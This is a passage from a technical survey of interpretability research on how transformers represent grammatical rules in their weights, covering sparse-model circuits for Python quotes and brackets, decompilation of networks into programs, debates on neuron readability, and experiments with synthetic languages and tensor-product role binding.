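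Context-free recognition can need even fewer sequential steps. According to *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026), transformers can recognise any context-free language with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the string's length, if the input also includes many blank padding symbols. Grammars that allow only one tree per string need less padding. This is another way weights could implement a grammar without going through the tree level by level.

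The same rule could be an entry in a query-key matrix in one network and a row of an MLP's lookup table in another. Probes might recover the same tree from both networks, so a successful probe doesn't show where the rule is stored.

### How a network learns the parts of a grammar

In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) studied how small transformers learn subgrammars during training. One kind of subgrammar consists of everything that a particular symbol can produce. In a programming language, for example, the rules for arithmetic expressions form a subgrammar of the rules for whole programs.

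They prove that a language model's error, measured by KL divergence, is a sum of the errors on the parts. If S always becomes an 8 followed by a 7, then

error on S = error while producing the 8 + error while producing the 7.

The same formula applies recursively to each part. It follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for every language model, whatever its weights. If the model also predicts each subgrammar the same way wherever it occurs, each term is the ordinary error on that subgrammar multiplied by how often the subgrammar occurs.

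Training reduces the whole sum, so the objective doesn't require the network to master one part before starting another. Under further assumptions, which Schulz and colleagues call strong, the theory predicts that all subgrammars improve in parallel, and in their experiments they did. They contrast this with children, who master simple structures first, and with a 2024 study by Cagnetta and Wyart, in which learning went through distinct stages. That study used grammars without recursion and had networks predict only the last symbol of each string, which may explain the difference.

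Allen-Zhu and Li's probes of a network with relative positions show that it learned the lower levels of the tree sooner, but didn't finish them before it made progress on the higher ones. After 2,500 training steps, the probes could already recover the lowest symbols perfectly, but those just below the root only 71% of the time. Accuracy near the root rose to 91% by 25,000 steps and ended at about 93%. Over the same period, accuracy at the middle level rose from 87% to 94%.

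Schulz and colleagues also trained some networks first on a subgrammar and then on the full grammar. This improved the final predictions only when the network was tiny compared with the grammar, but it consistently made the activations separate subgrammar strings from other strings more clearly. As with brackets, networks that perform similarly on the same language can differ internally, in this case because of the order of the training data.

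Their networks also predicted a subgrammar less well after deeply nested prefixes, though prefix length made no difference. In a context-free grammar, a symbol's rules are the same wherever the symbol occurs, so a network that stored each rule once and applied it everywhere should not have this problem. These networks apparently learned something that agrees with the rules only in contexts common in training.

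### From symbols to rules

Allen-Zhu and Li's probes recover the symbols 8, 7 and S from the activations for a particular string. The rule S → 8 7 would have to be in the weights that turn 8 and 7 into S. Schulz and colleagues, summarising earlier work, credit Allen-Zhu and Li with showing how transformers encode rewrite rules in their internal states, which is more than the probes show. Allen-Zhu and Li themselves write that they can't determine the function of each neuron.

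Their experiments include one direct reading of weights, in a variant of the task where random words replace the symbols 1, 2 and 3. Each symbol stands for a category of words, like "noun" or "verb", and its replacement comes from that category. The vocabulary had 90 or 300 words, and in some versions a word could belong to several categories. With relative positions and 300 words, 98.9% to 100% of the generated strings were valid.

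After training, words from the same category had similar columns in the embedding matrix E. A researcher could recover the categories by comparing these columns, without running any text through the network. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect this comparison. We also know without an intervention that the network uses this information, because it can distinguish words only by their embeddings and so has to treat words with nearly identical embeddings alike.

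The categories amount to the lowest rules of the grammar, which list the words that can stand for a 1, a 2 or a 3. They contain nothing about the order of the categories or about any symbol higher in the tree.

The network with fixed attention has no trained query or key matrices, so whatever it learned about the higher rules must be in its embeddings, value matrices, MLPs and unembedding. Its attention only averages over fixed windows, so the MLPs are the main place where it can combine an 8 and a 7 in a way that depends on both. This resembles the lookup tables of Nandakumar and colleagues more than the attention matrices of Zhao and colleagues, but it follows from the network's design alone and doesn't depend on anyone finding a table in its MLPs. Ordinary networks can also use their query-key matrices, so they might store the rules elsewhere.

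An intervention could test whether a network combines symbols as a rule requires. In the small grammar, a researcher could replace the encoding of an 8 with that of a 9 in the activations where the 8 has ended, then check whether the network now predicts another 8 instead of a 7. If so, the network would be using the symbol that the probe found. Finding the rule itself would still require tracing which weights produce the change. Nandakumar and colleagues call the link between their construction and trained networks a central challenge for future work, and suggest automatic methods that search a network for the small set of connections responsible for a task.

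## Networks constrained to be readable: discrete programs and sparse models of code

Trained weights are hard to read partly because ordinary training doesn't reward readability. Some researchers therefore restrict what a network can learn so that people can understand its rules. They either make the network's variables discrete, so that it can be converted to code, or force most of its weights to be zero.

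### One variable at a time

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers that can always be converted into a readable program. Tracr works in the opposite direction, turning a finished program into weights. Like Tracr, these transformers store each variable in its own coordinates in the residual stream, with one coordinate per possible value, as *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains. The first two variables are the symbol and its position. With eight symbols and eight positions, they take up 16 coordinates, two of which are 1 and the rest 0.

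Each time a part of the network reads from the residual stream, it can read only one variable. An ordinary query matrix can mix all 16 coordinates, but here a query comes either from the symbol or from the position. If a head compares the current symbol with earlier symbols, an eight-by-eight table fully describes its query-key matrix. Each row can become a condition in a program, such as "if the current symbol is `b`, attend to an `a`". Because the conversion is exact, the program covers every input the network can take, whereas Huang and colleagues could only check their programs on samples of strings.

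Networks constrained in this way are hard to train because gradient descent makes small adjustments, and there is nothing halfway between reading the symbol and reading the position. Friedman and colleagues therefore trained probabilities for the discrete choices and derived a definite program from them at the end. This worked on several artificial and real tasks, but accuracy was often lower, especially on longer inputs. For many tasks, the search was at fault, because training failed to find a perfect program that the researchers could write by hand within the same constraints.

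An exact program can also be hard to understand. Friedman and colleagues note that a reader can trace information through their programs, even with an ordinary debugger, but that some of the programs are complicated and unintuitive. Training didn't reliably find short solutions.

### A program from the Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) builds on this design but makes each variable a single number. In its Discrete Transformer, an attention head copies the number at one earlier position instead of averaging over several. The MLP consists of small separate units, each of which typically reads two numbers and produces one. Every result becomes a new variable, and the old ones stay unchanged.

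The network gradually chooses which variables to read. For each choice, it scores the possible variables, divides the scores by a "temperature", and applies a softmax. For scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives shares of 73% and 27%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first variable more than 99.99%. (The real procedure also involves random sampling.) Lowering the temperature during training shifts the network from reading a mixture of variables to reading a single one. Zhang and colleagues found that the networks learned their tasks before all the choices had become discrete, so the program becomes readable after it becomes correct. The copying networks of Huang and colleagues also became decompilable late.

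The conversion to code has three steps:

1. For each attention head, a test on sample inputs checks whether the head nearly always looks a fixed number of positions back, or nearly always picks the largest or smallest number in a window.
2. For each MLP unit, a search program looks for a short formula that reproduces the unit's outputs on sample inputs.
3. Starting from the network's output, the method replaces each variable by its definition until only the input symbols remain.

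One of the recovered algorithms, `parity_last2`, determines whether exactly one of the last two bits is a 1. In simplified form, it amounts to this:

```
def parity_last2(x, i):
    a = x[i]
    b = x[i-1]              # attention: one position back
    return a + b - 2*a*b    # MLP: 1 if the bits differ
```

An MLP unit doesn't multiply its inputs, but two hidden units are enough to compute r(a + b) − 2r(a + b − 1), where r replaces negative numbers with zero. When a and b are bits, this equals `a + b - 2*a*b`, which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. But when a = b = 1/2, the hidden units give 1 and the formula gives 1/2. The extracted code can therefore give the right answer for every string of bits without being a transcription of the weights. Despite the paper's title, much of the method relies on observing how the parts behave, which is weaker evidence about the weights than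 Friedman and colleagues' exact conversion.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method performs about as well as MIPS, Michaud and colleagues' method for recurrent networks, on the discrete tasks common to both. Unlike MIPS, it also handles calculations with continuous numbers.

A network's design influences which rules it can learn. A head that copies a single number can't average over the string, so the Discrete Transformer has no direct equivalent of the bracket counters that Huang and colleagues extracted. Zhang and colleagues steered a network towards a different program for the same task by changing its architecture. Such a program may reflect the constraints more than how an unconstrained transformer would solve the task.

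### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI restricted the connections between variables instead of the variables themselves. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, including the embeddings. A mild further constraint leaves about a quarter of the activations nonzero at each point where the network reads or writes.

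After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. Training still adjusts every weight, including those set to zero, so a connection can return if its new value is large enough. The network starts out dense, and the permitted number of nonzero weights falls during training.

Sparsity also fixes the axes of the residual stream, which are largely arbitrary in an ordinary transformer. In a sparse transformer, almost any rotation of them would fill the matrices with nonzero numbers and violate the constraint. A single coordinate, which Gao and colleagues call a channel, can therefore have a meaning that doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

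To find the part of a model responsible for a particular behaviour, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two next tokens, then pruned the model separately for each task. Every neuron and channel had a gate like those in Huang and colleagues' pruning method, and closing the gate replaced the activation with its average over the training text. Pruning minimised the task error plus a penalty for the size of the circuit. The target was usually a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

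Pruning alone can mislead, because Wen and colleagues proved that it can turn a large random network into almost any small one. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested the full model with only the circuit removed, and it did much worse on the task. So the circuit is enough for the task, and the full model depends on it.

### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a single quote has to close with a single quote, and the same goes for double quotes. In this task, the code stops inside a string and the model has to choose the right kind of quote. Gao and colleagues drew the whole circuit, with 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and 9 connections. It works as follows:

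1. The first MLP reads the embeddings of the tokens `('` and `("`, each of which combines a bracket with a quote. It writes to two channels. The "quote detector" is positive for both tokens, and the "quote type" is positive for the double quote and negative for the single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The last token always sends the same positive query, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the last position. This determines which closing quote gets the higher score.

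With idealised numbers, the two channels look like this for the code `print('hi there`:

| | `print` | `('` | `hi` | `there` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote detector | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quote type | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

If the query multiplies the detector by 10, the opening quote gets e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 3), or about 99.99%, of the attention. The last position therefore receives a value close to −1, which stands for a single quote.

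This circuit is among the closest results in trained networks to a rule written in the weights. Its four main components (two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel) have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found it by following connections, without any examples of the task.

The circuit covers only part of Python's rule for strings. It determines which type of quote would close the string, but the task doesn't test whether the string should end yet. As described, it also doesn't favor the more recent of two opening quotes. In `f("a") + g('b`, it would attend equally to both, and the signals for the two quote types would cancel. The full model may handle such code with other components. Gao and colleagues claim only that the mechanism explains the examples in their task. Some of its nodes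 respond to other things elsewhere in the training text.

### Counting opening brackets

In the second task, the model has to close a Python list with `]` if it is flat, as in `[5, 3, 8`, and with `]]` if it is nested, as in `[5, [3, 8`. The circuit has three steps:

1. The embedding of the opening bracket writes to three channels, which together act as a bracket detector.
2. A head in layer 2 attends almost equally to all tokens and averages the detector. The result is proportional to A/n, where A is the number of opening brackets and n is the number of tokens so far.
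3. A head in layer 4 turns this average into a yes or no. It uses the average as its query, and the tokens compete for its attention with a "sink", a fixed alternative that contributes nothing. If the average is small, the sink gets nearly all the attention. If it is large, the tokens win, and the head raises the score of `]]`.

A softmax works well as a switch. If the sink scores 5, a single competing token gets 5% of the attention when it scores 2 and 95% when it scores 8.

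Unlike the counters that Huang and colleagues extracted from ordinary transformers, the Python circuit, as Gao and colleagues describe it, doesn't subtract closing brackets or correct for the number of tokens. The average is 1/10 after ten tokens of a flat list, but 2/40, or 1/20, after 40 tokens of a list nested two deep. A threshold that treats the first list as flat will therefore treat the second as flat too.

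Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this mistake. On long nested lists, it predicted `]` instead of `]]`, and the error closely followed the size of the average. They also made it close a flat list with `]]` by placing a code comment with unmatched opening brackets before the list. The circuit thus correctly predicted errors on inputs outside the task used to find it. It also shows that the model had learned a rough substitute for the bracket rule, rather than the rule itself, that works on typical lists.

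### Following a variable

The third circuit is less complete. If a program starts with `current = set()`, a later use of `current` can continue with `.add`. If it starts with `current = ""`, the variable is a string, so `+=` is appropriate. Python's context-free grammar permits both continuations, so this task concerns the meaning of code as well as its form.

Gao and colleagues believe the model solves it with two attention heads. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the token `set()` or `""`. When the name occurs again, a head in layer 6 attends to a position that holds the same name and retrieves the value there. This is much like an induction head, with the variable's name in place of the previous symbol.

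The three circuits differ in how easily one could isolate them from the rest of the model:

| Circuit | Main components | Connections to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Closing quote | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 |
| List depth | 6 channels | 283 |
| Variable type | 7 attention channels | 100 |

The description of the list circuit also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate, which they admit can hide overlapping functions. They spent about a day on each circuit. They had chosen the three tasks because they looked simple, so the other 17 tasks may well have messier circuits.

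### Circuit size and the cost of sparsity

Across all 20 tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. The researchers pruned both models with the same method and compared circuits with the same error, so the difference is not just due to the pruning.

Making a model of a given size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks its circuits and improves its predictions. The larger model has more possible connections, but fewer actual connections per neuron. So far, Gao and colleagues have had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

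The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of equal ability, both for training and for use. Computers multiply full matrices very efficiently but gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train the most advanced models this way. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, they instead hope to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They also acknowledge that large parts of the existing sparse models remain unexplained.

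### Bridges to an ordinary model

Since ordinary models are dense, Gao and colleagues also tried to link sparse models to dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them before every attention layer and MLP. Training rewarded accurate translation and mixed runs that gave the same predictions as the dense model alone. In a mixed run, one model does the first part of the computation and the other does the rest.

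They then changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model. In the first experiment, the text contained a double-quoted string, and they set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value for a single quote. This sharply raised the dense model's probability of a single quote. In the second, the code ended with `return True`, which should be followed by a new line. They changed a channel that tracks whether a line began with a word like `while` or `if`. The dense model became more likely to continue with a colon, as it would after `while True`, but the effect was weaker than in the first experiment.

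The experiments show that a direction in the dense model's activations encodes the type of quote and affects that model's output, but not that its weights compute or use the type in the same two steps. Training had forced the sparse model to imitate the dense one, and many different mechanisms could produce activations that translate well. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they tested only two hand-selected channels.

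### From constrained networks to ordinary ones

The quote circuit in the sparse transformer proves that some transformer weights hold the rule in a readable form and that training under a constraint can find them. Ordinary training may not find them, since the work on balanced brackets shows that many different sets of weights implement the same grammar. Pruning also found circuits sixteen times larger in dense models than in sparse ones, and it should have had a better chance of finding the small circuits if dense models contained them.

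The long lists provide some evidence in the other direction, because Gao and colleagues found that dense models of similar ability failed on them in the same way. That suggests dense models also judge depth from an average. However, any mechanism that relies on averaging would weaken as the list grows, so the shared error doesn't show that dense models use the same three steps. Huang and colleagues' programs are better evidence on this point because they came from transformers trained without a sparsity constraint, although those networks were tiny and trained only on brackets.

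A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. It tested OpenAI's sparse Python model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, and that this isn't true of dense models. So the sparsity constraint seems to create much of the readability, at least for individual weights.

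Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the neurons in the MLPs of language models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list, in the hope that each item has a clear meaning. Arora and colleagues found that the original neurons were just as sparse, which let them trace circuits through the neurons without a second network.

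### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons in ordinary networks each have one understandable function, so researchers can study them without first untangling the network. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Many researchers had doubted that individual neurons have clear functions, because some respond to things that seem unrelated. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones, which works if the concepts rarely occur together. If superposition were common, a neuron's strongest responses would reveal little about its function. Gao and colleagues use sparsity to discourage this overlap.

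The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, an explanation researchers can test with other images. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables and fox faces, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

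Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but says 99% to 100% were easy to interpret in the new version. He blames the earlier result on a poorly designed network and poor tools. Versions of the new network remained readable across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, each neuron covered a broader concept, such as many kinds of car, instead of several unrelated ones.

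Cammarata's evidence for language models is less complete. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and he appears to count these separately. He says the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

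Cammarata explains most apparent mixtures of unrelated functions in a neuron by what he calls recursive generalization, in which the neuron acquires related functions during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes another example, a neuron that responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata found that the decoded addresses and the translated Bengali both contained words with "pr".

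### Objections to the claim

With examples like these, a researcher who is free to decode, translate or generalise until the cases fit together could find a common description for almost any collection. A stricter test would fix the description first, then measure how well it predicts the neuron's response to new text, including weak activations. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raises a related objection in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the examples still mix meanings, and he does not think the essay significantly changes the overall picture.

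The rise in the numbers is also hard to interpret. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Mowshowitz points out that this and the new figure of 90% don't measure the same thing. The Hindustan Times reports a closer comparison on the same model, in which Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Chance would typically shift that result by only a few percentage points. But the tools and the standard of judgement have changed since 2023, so we don't know how much of the increase comes from better explanations.

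Other critics doubt that readable neurons would amount to an understanding of the network. Nanda worries in the Hindustan Times that labels for individual neurons may not reveal what the neurons do in combination. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Dean Ball, a writer sympathetic to the essay, cautions in his newsletter *Hyperdimensional* that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons but wrong about the implications.

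The claim avoids one difficulty with reading weights, which is that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons among themselves would change the network's output. Individual neurons can therefore have a meaning in an ordinary dense model.

But a neuron's label describes only what activates it, and a rule of grammar also depends on the connections between neurons and other parts of the network. In the sparse Python model, a quote detector would be of little use without the attention head that finds the opening quote and the weights that turn its type into a prediction. Those connections are few enough to draw, but each neuron in a dense model has thousands, and the tests on individual weights found that most of them can't be explained one by one. Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron,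 the rules would still be hard to read from the weights.

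## Human languages and artificial languages modelled on them

The circuits that Gao and colleagues found in sparse models handle rules that anyone can look up in a Python manual. English has no complete manual, and its rules have exceptions. Most verbs form the past tense with *-ed*, but a learner has to memorise *went* and *sang*. In Esperanto, a language designed in the 1880s to be easy to learn, every verb ends in *-as* in the present tense and *-is* in the past.

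A regular language has a shorter description, so a network trained on one might have more readable weights. Researchers could test this directly by training identical networks on languages that differ only in regularity, then comparing how much of each grammar they can recover from the weights. In *Analyzing the Linguistic Priors of Language Models with Synthetic Languages*, Tosolini and Blevins (2025) carried out the first half of such a test, varying the grammar but measuring only the networks' behaviour.

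### Verbs with one pattern or sixty-four

Tosolini and Blevins's artificial languages have about 2,000 verbs and 4,000 nouns, and a probabilistic context-free grammar generates the sentences. A verb's ending shows the person and number of its subject. The endings depend on the verb's class, as in Spanish, where *hablar* gives *habla* and *comer* gives *come*. No two classes share an ending, and every verb follows the pattern of its class. Tosolini and Blevins varied the number of verb classes from one to 64 in eight settings, and generated ten languages for each.

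With six combinations of person and number, 2,000 verbs have 12,000 forms. In a language with one verb class, six endings produce them all. With 64 classes, a speaker needs 384 endings and has to know the class of every verb. These languages contain no true exceptions, but each added class brings them closer to a language in which every verb is irregular.

Tosolini and Blevins trained 800 networks with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, using training sets of 100 to a million sentences. Half the networks started from random weights and half from the weights of the English GPT-2. The tests use pairs of sentences that differ only in the verb's ending, and a network passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. In the agreement test, the wrong ending belongs to another person or number. In the class test, the wrong ending fits the subject but comes from another verb class.

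More classes made agreement slower to learn. With one class, networks that started from random weights got 76.2% of the agreement pairs correct after 100 sentences. With 64 classes, they needed 10,000 sentences to do about as well. After a million sentences, the networks scored at least 97.5% on familiar verbs in every language, even with 64 classes, which is far more than most human languages have.

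The networks did worse on new verbs, and the drop grew with the number of classes. In the class test, a network can only guess the class of a verb it has never seen, so Tosolini and Blevins also gave it one correct example first. Suppose class A has the endings *-ka* for "I" and *-lo* for "they", while class B has *-su* and *-pi*. Someone who has seen *tamka* once can work out that the "they" form is *tamlo*, not *tampi*. The networks trained from random weights still scored no better than chance. They had learned which endings go with thousands of familiar verbs, but not how to use one form of a new verb to predict the others.

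Networks that started from the English GPT-2 reached about 68% on this test after training on few sentences. Tosolini and Blevins attribute this to copying, because the correct form is identical to the example about one time in six. But a network that copied in those cases and chose at random in the rest would score 1/6 + 5/6 · 1/2, or about 58%, so copying may explain only part of the result.

A network trained on a perfectly regular language therefore doesn't necessarily learn the regularity. A network with 124 million weights has little need to compress 12,000 verb forms. Accuracy in the class test was slightly higher with 32 or 64 classes than with fewer. Tosolini and Blevins suggest that this is because each ending then follows fewer verbs, which makes the pairing more predictable. If they are right, the weights hold something like the transition table for a⁺b⁺c⁺d⁺e⁺, but with a column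 for every verb. Such a table might be easy to read, but it would list verbs with their endings rather than give the short grammar that generated them.

Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) report in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* that transformers learned an irregular pattern of Spanish verbs, but that none of them generalised it the way people do.

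### Impossible versions of English

A language can also be regular without resembling any human language. If we reverse the word order of every English sentence, the result has the rules of English plus one more, which has no exceptions. Linguists call such languages impossible because they believe no child could acquire them. Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well, and that we therefore can't learn anything about human language from the models.

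Experiments on this claim disagree, partly because they measure different things. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2026), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found that GPT-2 mostly learns a language and its impossible counterpart equally easily. Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, found that models learn implausible languages more slowly but end up with similar scores on some measures. According to *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), larger models can learn impossible languages that retain the meaning of the original text. Only one alteration, a random shuffle of each sentence, had no consistent rule to learn.

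*Scaling Makes It Possible* measures learning by perplexity, the usual score for next-word prediction. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. In *When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?*, Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater (2026) object that perplexity and learning speed don't directly measure the abilities a speaker needs. They trained GPT-2-style models on altered versions of English and tested two such abilities separately.

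In the first test, the models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using pairs from a benchmark called BLiMP. This ability declined only gradually, and the decline depended on the language's information locality, which is roughly how much nearby words reveal about each other. The models did much worse in the second test, which was writing, and produced far fewer good sentences at longer lengths.

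A small chance of error at each word could explain both results. If that chance is 2%, 18% of ten-word sentences and 45% of thirty-word sentences contain an error.

Some of these comparisons may also use the wrong languages. Kallini and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-2 models learn impossible versions of English less well than English. Hunter objects in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024) that their experiments don't test the distinction linguists care about. In a constituency-based language, rules apply to whole phrases. To turn *the doctor who called will leave* into a question, English moves *will* in front of the entire subject, however long it is. A rule based on counting words would be impossible in a human language. To show that networks prefer rules about phrases, researchers have to compare the two kinds of rule directly.

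These results all concern behaviour, but they suggest that a test of whether weights are readable should vary locality as well as regularity. Networks seem to learn local languages more easily, and the clean transition tables that Huang and colleagues recovered all came from languages in which the current symbol alone determines what can come next.

### A known grammar on the scale of English

When researchers fail to find a grammatical rule in a network trained on real English, the result is hard to interpret. The network may not have learned the rule, the search method may have missed it, or fluent English may not require it. In *Transparency at the Source* (2023), Jumelet and Zuidema proposed training networks on text from an artificial grammar that is almost as rich as English but completely known.

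Jumelet and Zuidema estimated the grammar from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books. Ordinary categories are too coarse for realistic text. For example, a rule that combines any noun phrase with any verb phrase can't capture that dogs are more likely to bark than cats. They therefore used a method that repeatedly splits each category into finer ones and keeps only the splits that make the text noticeably more probable. This increased the number of categories from 96 to 718.

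The finished grammar has 54,497 words and about 2.5 million rules. Some 2.22 million of the rules, nearly nine tenths, only state which words can belong to a category. The other 285,000 or so describe how phrases are built. Jumelet and Zuidema used the grammar to generate 7.5 million sentences of training text, containing 97 million words.

Because they know the grammar, they can compute the lowest perplexity any model could reach. The correct probability of a word w after a given beginning is

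P(w | beginning) = P(beginning followed by w) / P(beginning),

where each probability on the right is the share of the grammar's sentences that start that way. Take the small grammar that generates `331221`, and suppose all the rules for a symbol are equally likely. Half of its strings start with `331`, and three eighths start with `3312`. After `331`, a perfect model would therefore give the symbol 2 a probability of 3/4.

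Jumelet and Zuidema found large differences between architectures and training objectives in how close the networks came to the lowest possible perplexity. They also used probes to compare the networks' activations with the grammar's symbols and found that different classes of words were learned in very different ways. These methods measure the networks' behaviour and activations, not their weights.

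Even a perfect decompiler that recovered every rule of the source grammar from the network's weights would return 2.5 million rules. Researchers would need a more compact description to understand such a network, for example in terms of subjects, verbs and objects.

### Binding words to roles

One such description treats a sentence as a set of words, each in a role. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks represent sentences this way, using a formula that co-author Paul Smolensky introduced in the late 1980s.

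The simplest way to represent several words in one vector is to add their vectors, but this loses their order. Let *chocolate* be (1, 2) and *milk* be (3, 0). Then *chocolate milk* and *milk chocolate* both become (4, 2). Smolensky's formula also gives each role, here the word's position, a vector, and combines it with the word's vector before adding. Let the first position be (1, 1) and the second be (1, −1).

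The combining operation, written ⊗ and called the tensor product, multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. This gives a small matrix for each word:

| Binding | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| *chocolate* ⊗ first | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| *milk* ⊗ second | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |
| Sum for *chocolate milk* | 4, −2 | 2, 2 |
| Sum for *milk chocolate* | 4, 2 | 2, −2 |

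The two phrases now have different representations, and we can recover the words from them. To find the first word of *chocolate milk*, we multiply each row of its sum by the first role's vector, entry by entry, add the products, and divide by 2. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (2 + 2)/2 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for *chocolate*. The same calculation with the second role's vector, (1, −1), gives (3, 0), the vector for *milk*.

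The full formula is

vector = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where each f is a word's vector (the "filler") and each r is the vector for its role. The matrix W and the vector b convert the sum into a vector of the same size as the network's. McCoy and colleagues fit them to the network's activations, so W isn't one of the network's own weight matrices. It can absorb any rotation of the residual stream.

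A network could instead store "*chocolate* in first position" as a single item unrelated to "*chocolate* in second position". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) argues that this would require far too many items for a human language. With 50,000 words and 100 roles, for example, the network would need five million vectors, while the binding formula needs 50,100.

### Replacing a network's vectors with a formula

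McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER. They first fit the formula to the vectors that a network computes for many inputs. They then replace the network's vectors with the formula's and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

This test can fail, as McCoy and colleagues found when they trained ten recurrent networks to reverse lists of up to six letters and tried several sets of roles. When a letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list, the networks were right at least 99.98% of the time with the formula's vectors. They did poorly when the role was the position counted only from the left, and also when all letters had the same role, which reduces the formula to a plain sum. Roles based on each letter's neighbours were less successful than counting from both ends, although there are 729 of them instead of 21, so a good fit doesn't come just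 from having more numbers to adjust.

McCoy and colleagues next examined the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence in seven large language models. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave that network the formula's vectors instead. The network perfectly reconstructed sentences such as *The spy helped the poet*. For more complex sentences, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on syntax. The full stop's vector apparently records mainly word order.

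The formula's vectors often gave better reconstructions of the complex sentences than the model's real vectors did. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights, accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model follows the formula only approximately, and that the formula removes the noise. The comparison favours the formula, though, because the formula receives every word and its role directly and so can't lose any of them.

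Because a separate network read out the bindings, these results don't show that the language models themselves use them. McCoy and colleagues so ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS, using six tasks. Three were grammatical: turning a sentence into the passive, the present tense or a yes/no question. The others were arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of Python code. At all 25 layers, they replaced the vectors for the variable part of the input with vectors computed from a formula, which they fitted separately for each layer and task.

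In the best version, each word's vector contains that word and all the words before it. The roles are pairs, because the same earlier word can relate differently to different later words. In *The tall poet helped the spy*, the word *tall* describes *poet* but is barely related to *spy*, so it has a different role in each of their vectors. With these roles, GPT-OSS performed almost as well as with its own vectors. The largest gap in average accuracy was 2.36%, on arithmetic, and the gaps on the three grammatical tasks were smaller.

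### Moving a word to another role

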